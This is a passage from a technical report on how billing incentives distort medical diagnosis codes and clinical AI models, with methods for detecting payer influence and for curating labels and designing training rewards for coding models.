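| Diagnosis | What is missing from the claims |
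|---|---|
| Acute stroke, on one physician claim | A stroke diagnosis on any hospital claim that year |
| Heart attack, on one physician or outpatient claim | A heart attack diagnosis on an inpatient claim within 60 days before or after |
| Blood clot (embolism), on one claim | Any prescription for an anticoagulant, the usual treatment |
| Lung or breast cancer, on one claim | Surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months before or after |

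In each case, the patient probably had the condition in the past, so the doctor should have coded a history of it, which adds nothing to the insurer's payment.

HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026) checked the stroke rule against charts from many insurers. The auditors sampled 97 people whose stroke code came from a physician and had no matching hospital record. The medical records supported none of the 97 codes, so the true share of flagged codes that are unsupported is very probably above 96%. According to Becker's *CMS may have overpaid MA plans $462M for unsupported acute stroke diagnoses*, the rule flagged 240,401 of the 773,999 members with an acute stroke code in 2020. Overpayments in the sample totaled $187,122, or $1,929 per person. At that rate, overpayments for all flagged members would be about $464 million, close to the official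 estimate.

The audit shows that this rule's flags are almost always right, but not how many false stroke codes the rule misses, because the auditors took no sample from the other 533,598 people. Some false codes would certainly pass. The Michigan rules flag a diagnosis only if it appears on a single claim, so they would miss a cancer that the patient no longer has if a doctor pasted it into the notes of two visits and billed it both times.

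The stroke rule works well because almost everyone with an acute stroke goes to hospital. Few other diagnoses lead so reliably to one kind of care. Doctors only monitor some small prostate cancers, and the anaemia codes after childbirth showed that a missing transfusion proves little. Checking for treatment also flags sick people who cannot get care. If a developer deleted every untreated diagnosis from a training set, the model would learn that patients with poor access to doctors are healthier than they are.

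For most conditions, the useful measure is how the discordant share of a code's patients changes over time or differs between hospitals. Suppose that 30% of patients with a vascular disease code have no related scan, prescription or specialist visit. That could be normal. If the share rises to 55% in two years while treatment guidelines stay the same, many of the new diagnoses are either milder or unsupported, and a reviewer can check the charts of the patients who lack related care.

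### Comparing payers and dates

Payment can also show up as a difference between patients whose insurers pay by different rules. Because the patients differ too, researchers should hold a measurement constant. They could take every patient at one hospital whose lowest sodium was between 125 and 129, and compare how often the hospital coded hyponatremia when the insurer paid by diagnosis-related group (DRG) and when it paid by the day:

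coding gap = P(code | sodium 125–129, paid by DRG) − P(code | sodium 125–129, paid by the day)

If the two probabilities were 60% and 45%, the gap among patients with similar blood results would be 15 percentage points. The infection-reporting study used the same reasoning to compare states with different reporting rules.

A gap of zero does not rule out billing influence, because a comparison within one hospital cannot detect a habit that affects both groups equally. Habits that began with Medicare can spread to all patients, since doctors rarely know how each patient's insurer pays and documentation staff may send the same queries for everyone. If there is a gap, it does not show which group's codes are more accurate. Traditional Medicare is a convenient baseline, but its own errors are largely unmeasured, as the argument over the RADV adjustment makes clear.

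Comparing the same people before and after they change insurers removes some of the differences between patients. Most Americans can join Medicare at 65, and a person's health usually changes little between the month before that birthday and the month after. A diagnosis that suddenly becomes more common at 65 may therefore reflect the new payer. It may also reflect people who put off seeing a doctor until they had Medicare. Researchers can check for this by looking for a similar jump in abnormal test results.

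When a payment rule changes, the patients before and after are usually alike, and the calculation is a difference between two changes:

payment effect = change in the repriced code − change in a similar code whose price stayed the same

One such date was 1 October 2026, when homelessness stopped counting as a complication or comorbidity (CC). Researchers could compare the change in how often hospitals record homelessness with the change for food insecurity, which was never a CC. If recording of both falls equally, something other than the payment change is probably the cause, such as a change in the staff who ask about social problems. If only recording of homelessness falls, the lost payment is the likely cause.

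Tests for breaks of this kind miss slow reactions. A test limited to the months after the 2021 reform of office-visit billing, when notes did not get shorter, would have found no sign of the old rule's influence. Hospitals can also react early, because CMS publishes most changes about two months before they begin. A date is useless if too many things change on it. The new edition of the ICD in October 2015, for example, left a break in almost every code. Researchers cannot apply the method precisely to MIMIC-IV, because the database protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates and revealing only a three-year period in which the care took place.

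### Changing only the insurer

A payer-swap test applies the idea of paired insurance cases to real charts. The tester sets the insurer field to A in every chart, records the predictions, then repeats the run with insurer B and changes nothing else. If f(x, insurer) is the model's prediction for a patient with features x, then

payer shift = average of f(x, A) − f(x, B) over all the charts

The same procedure works for a hospital's name. If the model generates text or simulated timelines, the tester has to run each version many times because the answers vary randomly.

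In a hypothetical test, a model estimates the chance of vascular disease for 1,000 charts. The average prediction is 18% with the payer field set to Medicare Advantage and 12% with it set to traditional Medicare, so the payer shift is 6 percentage points.

Some of that shift may be correct, because the insurer field can contain medical information that is missing from the rest of the chart. Americans under 65 usually qualify for Medicare because of a disability, so "Medicare" in a 50-year-old's chart is valid evidence of worse health. Medicare Advantage members could likewise be poorer or frailer than their other data indicate, so the tester needs an independent measure of disease. Suppose staff measure blood flow in the legs of a random sample of each insurer's members, and weight the samples so that both have the same mix of the model's other inputs. Suppose they find vascular disease in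 13% and 11%.

| | Medicare Advantage | Traditional Medicare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average prediction | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| Measured disease | 13% | 11% | 2 points |
| Excess prediction | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |

Real differences in health account for 2 of the 6 points. The other 4 arise because the model overestimates disease more in one group. The last row matters because the same shift could have a different cause. If the model had predicted 13% and 7%, the shift would still be 6 points and the unexplained part still 4, but the model would be right about Medicare Advantage members and would miss over a third of the disease in traditional Medicare. The remedy would then be to find the missing diagnoses, and lowering the Medicare Advantage predictions would make the model worse.

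Even the unexplained 4 points are only a sign that insurers' records differ. Home visits, record software and patients' habits can all produce such a gap without a change in price. Comparing diagnoses that raise the payment with ones that do not would help, since a general difference in record-keeping should affect both.

Researchers have used swaps to test language models for social bias. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often when the patient was described as having a high income. The study did not vary how the hospital was paid, but a payer swap could use much the same design.

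If changing a patient's insurer doesn't change a model's prediction, that is weak evidence that the model ignores payment. Comet, for example, has no insurer field but might infer the insurer from recurring codes. A tester would have to change those codes, which might produce a chart unlike any real one. Even with a simple model, changing the insurer can create an impossible patient, such as a healthy 30-year-old with traditional Medicare, and predictions for such patients mean little.

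### Errors at a payment threshold

A tester can check whether a coding model's mistakes cluster at payment thresholds, as the German birth weights did. For example, a second major complication or comorbidity (MCC) adds nothing to the payment, so mistakenly writing "acute on chronic" for chronic systolic heart failure raises the payment only if the stay has no other MCC. The tester can therefore compare how often the model makes this mistake in stays with and without another MCC.

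First, clinicians who cannot see the model's answers identify patients whose heart failure was only chronic. The tester then groups these patients by whether they have another confirmed MCC and counts how often the model writes "acute on chronic" in each group. Suppose the model writes it for 48 of 400 patients without another MCC (12%) and 28 of 400 patients with one (7%). The difference is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points.

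Patients with another MCC are sicker, so a model should, if anything, overstate their heart failure more often. If it does so less often, the result would be hard to explain by medicine alone, but the training notes could explain it. Documentation staff have less reason to query a heart failure diagnosis once a chart has an MCC, so the notes may contain the phrase less often. The model would then have learned a payment pattern from the text, which is what the test is meant to find.

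The tester should also count the reverse mistake, in which the model writes "chronic" for patients with a confirmed acute flare-up. A model that is simply inaccurate at this distinction will err in both directions. An insurer's claim-review model should get the same test, but there the tester should expect more errors toward lower severity, because those save the insurer money.

This method works only where a payment rule has a sharp cutoff. It would miss a model that slightly overstates every condition, and it cannot be used for risk scores in which each additional diagnosis adds a similar amount to the score.

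### Training before a rule change and testing after it

Developers can also use a price change to test a model. They train it on records from before the change, freeze it, and run it on patients from afterwards. If coding habits have changed but patients have not, the model will be less accurate on the codes whose prices changed and about as accurate as before on the rest.

This example uses the homelessness rule again, with invented numbers. A model trained on stays up to September 2026 predicts 200 homelessness codes and 300 food insecurity codes for a hospital's next group of patients. Staff record 150 and 285. The ratio of recorded to predicted codes is 0.75 for homelessness and 0.95 for food insecurity, the comparison code. Dividing 0.75 by 0.95 gives 0.79, so the ratio for homelessness is about 21% lower.

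For a disease with a laboratory measure, the tester can also score how well the model predicts that measure. If a model predicts an anaemia code less accurately after a price change but predicts a low blood count as well as before, the coding has changed rather than the patients' blood. If both predictions get worse, the patients or their treatment have probably changed too, and the payment rule may have nothing to do with the decline.

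A model that copied hospitals' old coding habits can also pass this test if hospitals keep those habits after the rule changes, because its output will still match the new codes. The test therefore detects billing influence only when hospitals change their coding in response to the new rule, so it is worth checking first whether the records show a break at that point.

### Scoring by payer and by direction of error

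All these tests are stronger with a direct measure of disease, and the most useful single table a developer could publish would compare predictions with that measure separately for each payer. An average over all patients can hide errors that cancel out, as happened with the two hospitals. For each payer, the developer would report

calibration error = average predicted risk − share of patients confirmed to have the disease

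A laboratory value is easy to use as the measure, but only tested patients have one. If doctors at a hospital order more blood tests for patients with one kind of insurance, more of those patients' illness will be confirmed. Chart review avoids some of this problem if reviewers take a random sample and don't know the patient's insurer or the model's answer. But they still read notes that may have been written with payment in mind. When a diagnosis depends on judgement, at least two reviewers should read each chart, because the visit-level experts at Oracle and its hospitals' coders agreed only about half the time.

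For a coding model, the developer should also count overcoding and undercoding separately and report the dollar value of the errors. Suppose that reviewers assign DRG 194 or 193 to each of 100 pneumonia stays. The model assigns the higher-paying DRG to 12 stays that should have had the lower-paying one, and makes the opposite mistake for four. At the fiscal 2026 base rate, each mistake changes the payment by $3,434, so the model overbills by a net (12 − 4) × $3,434 ÷ 100, or about $275 per stay. A second model that made 12 mistakes in each direction would have a net error of zero, so it would look better than the first on net payment even though it was less accurate.

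A model can overcode more often than it undercodes even if it did not learn to do so from bills. If most patients in the sample belong in the lower DRG, there are more chances to err upward. Dividing each error count by the number of patients for whom that error was possible corrects for this. Comparing the resulting rates with those of the hospital's own coders on the same charts shows whether the model overcodes more than they do or only matches them.

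### Looking inside a model

The tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something else about the patient, such as the insurer, from these activations. If the probe can predict the insurer when age, sex and diagnosis alone cannot, the model has kept information that distinguishes insurers.

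Models can pick up clues to a patient's insurance even from medical images. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms trained on normal chest X-rays can predict health insurance types*, trained image models to predict insurance type from X-rays that showed no disease. The models reached an AUROC of about 0.67 on images from the Boston hospital and 0.68 on a set from Stanford, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and differences in age, race and sex did not account for the result. Deleting the insurer field may therefore leave plenty of clues to a patient's insurance. These models were trained to predict insurance, however, so the study does not show that a diagnostic model uses it.

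Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out whether it uses the payer information it contains. They can weaken the internal feature associated with a payer and see whether the diagnosis changes. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) took a similar approach to race in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, using sparse autoencoders to find a feature in a language model that responded to mentions of Black patients in clinical notes and also to words such as "incarceration". Adjusting this feature reduced bias in simple tests but helped much less in realistic clinical tasks.

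Neither study looked for features tied to payment. A first attempt could use the charts from the threshold test, which are medically similar but differ in whether an MCC would raise the payment. If a coding model had a feature that was active only when the extra diagnosis raised the payment, and suppressing that feature removed the excess of errors that raise payment, that would be much better evidence than a probe alone. But a feature that responds to "acute on chronic" in every chart would have an ordinary medical meaning, and a researcher looking for billing influence could easily mislabel it as a billing feature. For now, a hospital will learn more from swaps and chart review, which measure the errors it cares about.

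### What buyers can find out

A hospital that buys a model usually has no access to its training data or internal activations, but in the United States a federal rule gives it some help. Since January 2025, HTI-1, which the federal health IT office issued in 2024, has required developers of certified record software to provide standard information about the predictive tools they supply. This information includes each tool's purpose, its inputs, how the developer selected the training data, and how well the tool performed in tests, including any tests on data from outside the original dataset.

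A hospital could learn from these disclosures that a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders as an input, or that nobody has validated it elsewhere. The disclosures are less useful for detecting billing influence. The rule calls for developers to disclose whether a tool uses characteristics such as race, language and social circumstances, but it does not specifically call for results by payer or separate rates of overcoding and undercoding. It also does not apply to a scribe or coding company that sells directly to hospitals and has no certified product.

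In December 2025, the same office proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the disclosure requirements, which it calls "model cards". The proposal has no legal force until the office makes it final, so a hospital negotiating a contract should check which version of the certification rules will apply during its term and write any information it needs into the contract.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides little information that helps buyers evaluate coding tools. It publishes summaries of the evidence for many of the medical devices it authorises, and buyers can often learn from them how the manufacturer decided which patients had the disease. But since 2016, federal law has excluded software for billing and other administrative work from the definition of a medical device. A tool that proposes an MCC for a claim can therefore reach hospitals without any FDA review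 of whether patients have the condition.

The hospital can test the product on its own patients before signing a contract. A few hundred clinician-reviewed charts, with the insurer recorded for each, would be enough for a first count of errors by insurer and direction. The vendor should be able to say who decided the correct answers in training, which years of records it used and whether a rejected suggestion ever becomes a training example. Any developer that built its own dataset will know these things, even if no rule requires it to publish them.

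## How to curate data and redesign training targets

Developers who find billing influence in their records can reduce it in several ways. The easiest only change how they handle the data, while the most demanding require clinicians to reread charts or developers to redefine success for the model.

### When each entry became available

Developers should keep the time at which the record system stored each code and note. Ramadan and colleagues measured how codes finalised after discharge inflate results. They recommend using the storage time because an entry's other timestamps can be earlier than when anyone could have read it. They also advise developers to set the prediction time first, check with clinicians and data staff which inputs existed by then, and publish a short statement of each input type's source and timing.

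Suppose a model makes a prediction for the woman with pneumonia at noon on her second day in hospital. The entries in this example are invented.

| Stored | Entry | Source | Usable at noon on day 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years earlier | Heart failure | Problem list | Yes |
| Day 1, 7 p.m. | Pneumonia on chest X-ray | Admission note | Yes |
| Day 2, 5 p.m. | Breathing easier at 8 a.m. | Progress note | No |
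| Day 3, 10 a.m. | Acute on chronic systolic heart failure | Reply to a documentation query | No |
| Six days after discharge | I50.23 | Coder | No |

A progress note may describe the morning but not be available to read until 5 p.m. *TWICE* (2026), which presents a generative model of intensive-care records, tested how much this delay matters. It had placed each note at the time of the care it described, which for about 10% of notes was before the note existed. Moving every note to its filing time lowered a comparison model's average AUROC only from 0.8444 to 0.8434, perhaps because the model received each note's type but not its text. *TWICE* placed diagnoses at discharge, so no earlier prediction could use them.

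If a database doesn't record when its codes were entered, the safe course is to drop them from any prediction about the same stay. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) left out MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes for this reason. The study also found that an earlier version of its model had received each patient's total time in intensive care, which nobody knows until the patient leaves, so it replaced all its earlier results. *AgentEHR* (2026) kept more of the record. It took the parts of the discharge summary that staff already knew at admission, such as the main complaint, and moved them to the start of the stay. It also deleted columns such as the time of death.

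Dropping codes also removes diagnoses that doctors knew early, such as a broken leg. Codes from previous stays can replace some of them, although Ramadan and colleagues warn that disputes with insurers may change those codes later. A problem list with entry times is another substitute, but MIMIC does not include one.

### Problem lists, repeated codes and misplaced labels

Many datasets merge the problem list with billing diagnoses, but a developer who keeps them separate can check which is more reliable. *Using whole genome scores to compare three clinical phenotyping methods* made this comparison with genetic data, which billing cannot influence. Billing data identified the most patients but performed worst, which suggests that many patients with only a billing diagnosis did not have the disease. The problem list distinguished patients better but added very few whom the other methods had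 missed.

Counting only patients with billing diagnoses from several visits brought the billing group closer to the other two. This filter is easy to apply, but it shrinks the dataset. *The Impact of Diagnostic Code Misclassification on Optimizing the Experimental Design* (Schrodi, 2017) modelled this trade-off for genetic studies. In a baseline example, requiring seven instances of a code gave the best chance of detecting a genetic link. Developers should not adopt seven as a rule, because the example's assumptions imply about 52 true cases among patients with at least one instance and about 102 among those with at least seven, which is impossible when the second group is part of the first. Repeated codes are also weak evidence where recording a diagnosis again brings in money, as in Medicare Advantage.

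Researchers can introduce larger errors than billing does when they attach codes to the wrong stay. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) traced the labels in a benchmark that combines chest X-rays with MIMIC-IV records. The benchmark took each patient's labels from the last admission listed in the file. Switching to the admission in which each X-ray was taken changed at least one label for 36.8% of the X-rays. A keyword search had also counted any code title ending in "infection" as a lung infection, and only 5.4% of the patients with that label had an infection of the lungs or airways. Neither error came from billing, and developers can find such mistakes by reading the code titles behind each label.

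### Copied and AI-drafted passages

Marking copied text is safer than deleting it, because deletion would hide that a doctor still considered an allergy relevant last week. Software can find repeated runs of words, keep the date and author of the first appearance, and tag the later copies. A developer training a language model can then give the copies less weight, and one using notes as evidence for a diagnosis can count ten copies as one statement. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) applies a related idea to coding models, accounting for redundancy when sampling notes for fine-tuning.

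AI-drafted passages need a tag too. The hospital would store the scribe's draft beside the signed note, along with the tool's version and any code the tool proposed. If the draft for the woman with pneumonia contained "acute on chronic" and her doctor signed it unchanged, a developer would know that the phrase was not an independent observation. The developer could leave such passages out of the training data, or train one model with them and one without and compare the two.

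Storing AI drafts costs little, but hospitals have to start saving them before they disappear, because nobody can reliably separate an AI scribe's sentences from a doctor's afterwards. Tracking the source of text is feasible, since logs at the Oregon hospital already distinguished typed, templated and copied text. However, a tag doesn't show whether the text is true, and a developer who discarded every AI-drafted passage would also lose real symptoms that a hurried doctor would have left out.

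### Labels from tests and treatment

Even when developers handle times and sources carefully, a model still learns to predict the billed code. Developers can replace that target with criteria that a program applies to test results and treatments. The best-known example is the Adult Sepsis Event from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* explains that sepsis codes are unreliable for tracking the disease, partly because hospitals are paid more when they code it.

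The definition follows the clinical criteria that Rhee and colleagues used in their comparison of sepsis trends. A patient must meet both conditions:

- **Presumed serious infection:** a blood culture and at least four days of new antibiotics, beginning within two days of the culture and including an intravenous drug. Patients who die or leave for hospice sooner need fewer days.
- **Organ failure within two days of the culture:** a new ventilator, a new drug to raise blood pressure, a lactate of at least 2.0, or a sharp worsening in a blood test of the kidneys, liver or platelets. For the kidneys, this means that creatinine doubled or estimated function halved.

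The doctors who reviewed charts for that study did not see the codes or know which patients met the definition. Their judgements also provide a way to test a broader set of codes.

| Method | Share of true cases found | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for severe sepsis or septic shock | 32.3% | 75.2% |
| Those codes, or an infection code plus an organ-failure code | 66.0% | 31.0% |
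| Clinical criteria | 69.7% | 70.4% |

Using more codes finds nearly as many cases as the clinical criteria, but more than two-thirds of the flagged patients do not have sepsis. The clinical criteria themselves find only 69.7% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 92%. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis* reviewed 12 studies, in which the share of patients flagged by codes who had sepsis ranged from 5.6% to 100%, with a median of 50%. A developer therefore cannot rely on an accuracy figure from another hospital.

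Clinical labels may also stay stable for longer. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, predicted risks diverged over time from recorded rates for delirium and sepsis, both labelled with discharge codes. The researchers suspect that their kidney injury model behaved differently because its labels came from laboratory values, which coding policies do not change. They did not test this explanation, and the three conditions differ in other ways.

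### Patients without a test result

Laboratory criteria can miss patients who were never tested. Rhee and colleagues treated a missing result as normal, reasoning that doctors skip tests when they do not expect an abnormal result. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have low sodium, but doctors test 90% of one group and 50% of the other, regardless of who is ill. The labels would show rates of 9% and 5%. A model trained on them would wrongly learn that low sodium is less common in the second group.

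Changes in testing can also create a false trend. When Rhee and colleagues included lactate in their definition, sepsis appeared to increase by 3.5% a year, because doctors were ordering the test more often. They left lactate out of their main trend analysis, which showed almost no increase.

The choice of threshold can also change which hospital appears to have the higher rate of a condition. Guo and colleagues found high potassium in 9.2% of admissions in Toronto and 6.5% of children's admissions at Stanford when they used each hospital's own normal range. When they used one threshold for both, the rates were 5.7% in Toronto and 7.5% at Stanford.

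Developers can reduce these problems by applying one threshold everywhere, marking untested patients as unknown, and reporting how often doctors tested each group. Payment probably distorts labels based on tests and treatments less than it distorts billing codes. A hospital can add a diagnosis by changing a few words in the record, but to create a false Adult Sepsis Event it would usually have to take a blood culture and give four days of antibiotics.

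Billing codes can return at a later stage, however. CDC has designed a measure that compares deaths among sepsis patients across hospitals:

mortality ratio = observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths

The measure described in CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* identifies sepsis from clinical data but uses claims to account for patients' other illnesses when predicting deaths. If a hospital had 100 deaths and fuller coding raised the prediction from 100 to 110, its ratio of actual to predicted deaths would fall from 1.00 to 0.91 with no change in its patients. The prediction also uses blood pressure and many laboratory values, which should limit the effect. According to CDC's *Get Ahead of Sepsis 2026 Partner Presentation* (2026), the agency was still testing the data pipeline with partner hospitals.

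### Combined evidence and chart review

Many of the diagnoses that payment affects most, such as acute heart failure, have no single test that establishes them. For acute heart failure, a program could look for three kinds of evidence: a note of new breathlessness or swelling, an X-ray or blood test that shows fluid or strain on the heart, and an intravenous drug that removes fluid. It might label a patient positive if the record contains at least two of these, uncertain if it contains one, and negative if it contains none. Genetics researchers have long worked in a similar way. *Genome-Wide Association Studies* describes how they use billing codes or a text search to select patients, then often add procedure codes and notes because billing codes alone are not enough.

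Language models make clinical notes easier to use. In *Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes* (2026), Meta's LLaMA 3 extracted five facts from each of 150 cancer notes, and five physicians annotated the same notes. The model was 86% accurate and found 94% of what the physicians found. These figures measure how well the model extracted information from the notes and don't show whether the notes were right about the patients.

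Software can also propose codes that coders missed. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) tried this on the Boston hospital's MIMIC-III records. The software proposed more codes for longer documents, which the researchers took as a sign that coders miss more in complicated cases. But longer documents also give the software more chances to make false matches, so clinicians should check a sample of its labels.

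Expert chart review takes the most labor. To limit the influence of billing, reviewers should see test results, images and drug doses before any list of diagnoses, and never see the billing codes or the insurer. Two reviewers should judge each chart, and a third should settle disagreements. At an assumed 15 minutes per chart, reading each of the 236,192 training stays in the DRG-Sapphire project once would take about 59,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work, while reading a sample of 1,000 would take 250 hours.

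A fair objection to chart review is that the reviewers have themselves learned billing rules. A professional coder may accept a diagnosis because a doctor wrote it down, which follows the rules but does not establish that the patient has the disease. Practising doctors are less prone to this, but they still read notes that other doctors wrote selectively. Kostopoulou and colleagues warn that when doctors record mainly the symptoms that fit their diagnosis, those symptoms look more predictive than they are.

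Review is still useful because reviewers can check a diagnosis against a sodium result or a scan, which does not depend on the wording of the note. Hospitals can also measure the remaining bias by giving the same charts to reviewers with and without coding experience. If the experienced coders accept more of the diagnoses that raise payment, but not more of the others, their training is probably affecting the labels.

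### Correcting a coded rate

A reviewed sample can correct statistics for patients whose charts nobody read. The earlier formula gives the coded rate from the true rate, the code's sensitivity (sens) and its false-positive rate (fpr). Rearranging it gives

true rate = (coded rate − fpr) ÷ (sens − fpr)

At Hospital B in the earlier example, where 13.5% of patients have the code, this is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. At Hospital A it is (0.069 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), also 10%, so the correction removes the whole apparent difference between the hospitals.

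The correction requires the right error rates for each place and period. Applying Hospital A's error rates to Hospital B would give 21%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. For a rare disease, a small mistake in the false-positive rate can produce an estimate below zero.

Real records can need a large correction. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, a German study, compared codes for severe sepsis with chart review. The codes identified 34.4% of true cases, and 83.3% of coded patients had the condition. The rate of severe sepsis was 1.4% according to the codes and 3.3% according to chart review. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.24%, which the formula turns into a true rate of about 3.4%. The close match with chart review only checks the arithmetic, because the error rates came from the same review. The coded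 patients were also more likely to die (41.9% against 27.8%), so a model trained on them would learn mostly from the worst cases.

The formula corrects the overall rate but not the individual labels. Of every 1,000 patients at Hospital B, 45 have a false code and 10 have the disease without a code. The formula gives the correct total of 100 sick patients but doesn't identify which 55 patients are mislabeled.

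A developer can still use the formula to correct a model's predictions if error rates are the same for all patients within each hospital. In the earlier example, a patient at A with a true risk of 30% received a prediction of 18.7%, lower than the 22% for a patient at B with a true risk of 20%. Applying the formula with each hospital's own error rates gives 30% and 20%, which restores the right order. But if coders at B add the code mainly for older patients, or only when a chart has no other major complication, one pair of error rates will not be enough for B.

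### Errors that vary between patients

*Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) presents a method for label errors that depend on the patient's characteristics. It needs a small trusted set of recorded labels that experts have marked as correct or incorrect, with some of each. One network learns to predict the disease. A second estimates the chance that a recorded label is correct, given that label and the patient's features. Both networks train first on the trusted set, then alternately on all the data, with less weight given to labels that are probably wrong.

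Down-weighting doubtful labels can harm under-served patients. Doctors may miss heart disease more often in women than in men, for example, so a filter that removes suspicious records would remove more women. Tjandra and Wiens compensate by giving each group a weight of

1 ÷ (1 − estimated share of wrong labels)

If 40% of women's labels and 20% of men's seem wrong, the average label weight is 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men. Multiplying each label's weight by its group's weight (1.67 for women, 1.25 for men) brings both averages back to 1. The women's records keep their full influence, but more of it now comes from labels that seem reliable. The developer has to know in advance which groups to protect.

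The researchers tested their method on predicting acute respiratory failure in MIMIC-III, using a trusted set of 2% of the training data, or roughly 250 stays. Their method scored 0.84 and the next best 0.81 on a measure that combined AUROC with how similar the error rates were for white and non-white patients. In tests on several datasets, performance fell noticeably when the trusted set was 3% of the training data or less, or when one group dominated it.

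Reviewing a few hundred charts takes modest effort, but the researchers created the errors themselves by treating the existing labels as true and flipping some according to randomly weighted features. Payment-driven errors could be harder to learn, especially if the data contain neither the insurer nor anything that reveals it. The trusted set would also have to include enough patients from each payment setting for the second network to learn how the settings differ.

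*Addressing label noise for electronic health records* (Yang, Triendl and colleagues, 2024) tested methods from image recognition that need no trusted set. Label smoothing trains the model toward slightly less certain answers. Mix-up blends the features and labels of two patients into an artificial example. Neighbour consistency penalises the model when its prediction for one patient differs from its predictions for similar patients, whatever their recorded labels.

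The researchers trained models to identify COVID-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of patients at a hospital group in Portsmouth, England. They relabelled some infected patients as uninfected and 0.5% of uninfected patients as infected. The table shows AUROCs for other patients from Portsmouth.

| Infected patients relabelled | Standard training | With neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.894 |
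| 10% | 0.890 | 0.885 |
| 20% | 0.879 | 0.882 |
| 40% | 0.856 | 0.884 |

Neighbour consistency helped most when many labels were wrong, improving results by up to 3.7 points across the test hospitals. Mix-up performed about as well, and label smoothing performed worst of the three.

These errors were random, so most patients similar to a mislabelled one still had the right label. But billing errors can affect similar patients together. If Hospital B gives an unsupported code to most patients with mildly abnormal results, most of each such patient's neighbours will have it too, and neighbour consistency could strengthen the error. Developers without a trusted set therefore have little protection against systematic errors.

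### Rewards for supported codes

A coding model needs a different remedy because it is meant to match the bill. Training rewarded DRG-Sapphire for producing the billed diagnosis-related group (DRG), whether or not the summary supported it. A developer could instead reward a code only when the doctor's note names the condition and the clinical findings support it. When only one of these is true, the model should send the doctor a question instead of assigning the code.

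| | Findings support the condition | Findings do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Note names the condition** | Assign the code | Ask the doctor to confirm or remove it |
| **Note does not name it** | Ask the doctor what the finding means | Leave the code out |

Suppose again that the woman's summary supports DRG 194, the hospital billed DRG 193, and the model answers 193 twice and 194 six times in eight answers. With the original reward, the 193 answers had an advantage of +1.73 and the 194 answers had −0.58. If the two points go to the supported DRG instead, the advantages become −1.73 for 193 and +0.58 for 194, so training pushes the model away from the unsupported code.

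For a full list of codes, the reward can treat the two kinds of error alike:

reward = −(unsupported codes listed + supported codes missed)

If p is the chance that a code is supported and each error carries a penalty of 1, listing the code has an average penalty of 1 − p and omitting it has an average penalty of p, so the model does best by listing codes that are more likely than not to be supported. If the penalty for an unsupported code were half that for a missed one, as in the revenue-sensitive score that Chen, Hsu and Chen proposed, the model would list any code with more than a one-in-three chance of being supported. The developer can also set a small penalty for referring a code to a doctor. With a referral penalty of 0.2 and equal penalties for the two errors, the model would refer codes when p was between 20% and 80% and decide the rest alone.

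The evidence must not come from the model itself, as it would if an AI scribe had drafted the note to fit a code. The reward should count only test results, treatments and statements that were already in the record when the tool made its suggestion. Checking this requires the storage times and AI tags described earlier. Reviewers should also look for conditions in the chart before seeing the model's list, or they will catch false codes more often than missing ones.

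Keeping revenue out of the reward means excluding its proxies as well as dollar amounts. DRG weights, extra credit for complications, and insurers' decisions to pay would all teach the model which codes are valuable. A penalty for each dollar overbilled would also give the model a reason to learn the price of each code. Equal penalties for every error avoid this, but they limit only the number of errors, so a model could still overbill by missing ten low-paying codes and adding ten high-paying ones. It is safer to catch this after training by calculating the net payment error on separate charts, and to withhold the model if the error is too large.

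This approach requires a reviewed answer for every stay used in the reward. The best version of DRG-Sapphire used a tenth of its training cases, or about 24,000 stays, for reinforcement learning. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about three years of full-time work. A developer could reduce this by using a program to label the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to clinicians. Ambience trained a model in a similar way, using labels that several clinicians had agreed on. It compared the model only with physicians and untuned models, so its figures do not show how much the better labels helped relative to billed codes.

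Hospitals may worry that such a model would earn them less because it would remove some unsupported codes, but its training would also reward finding real conditions that coders miss. In the study of newborns, the better model's correct diagnoses were worth more than the coders', although the researchers had not trained it to raise revenue.
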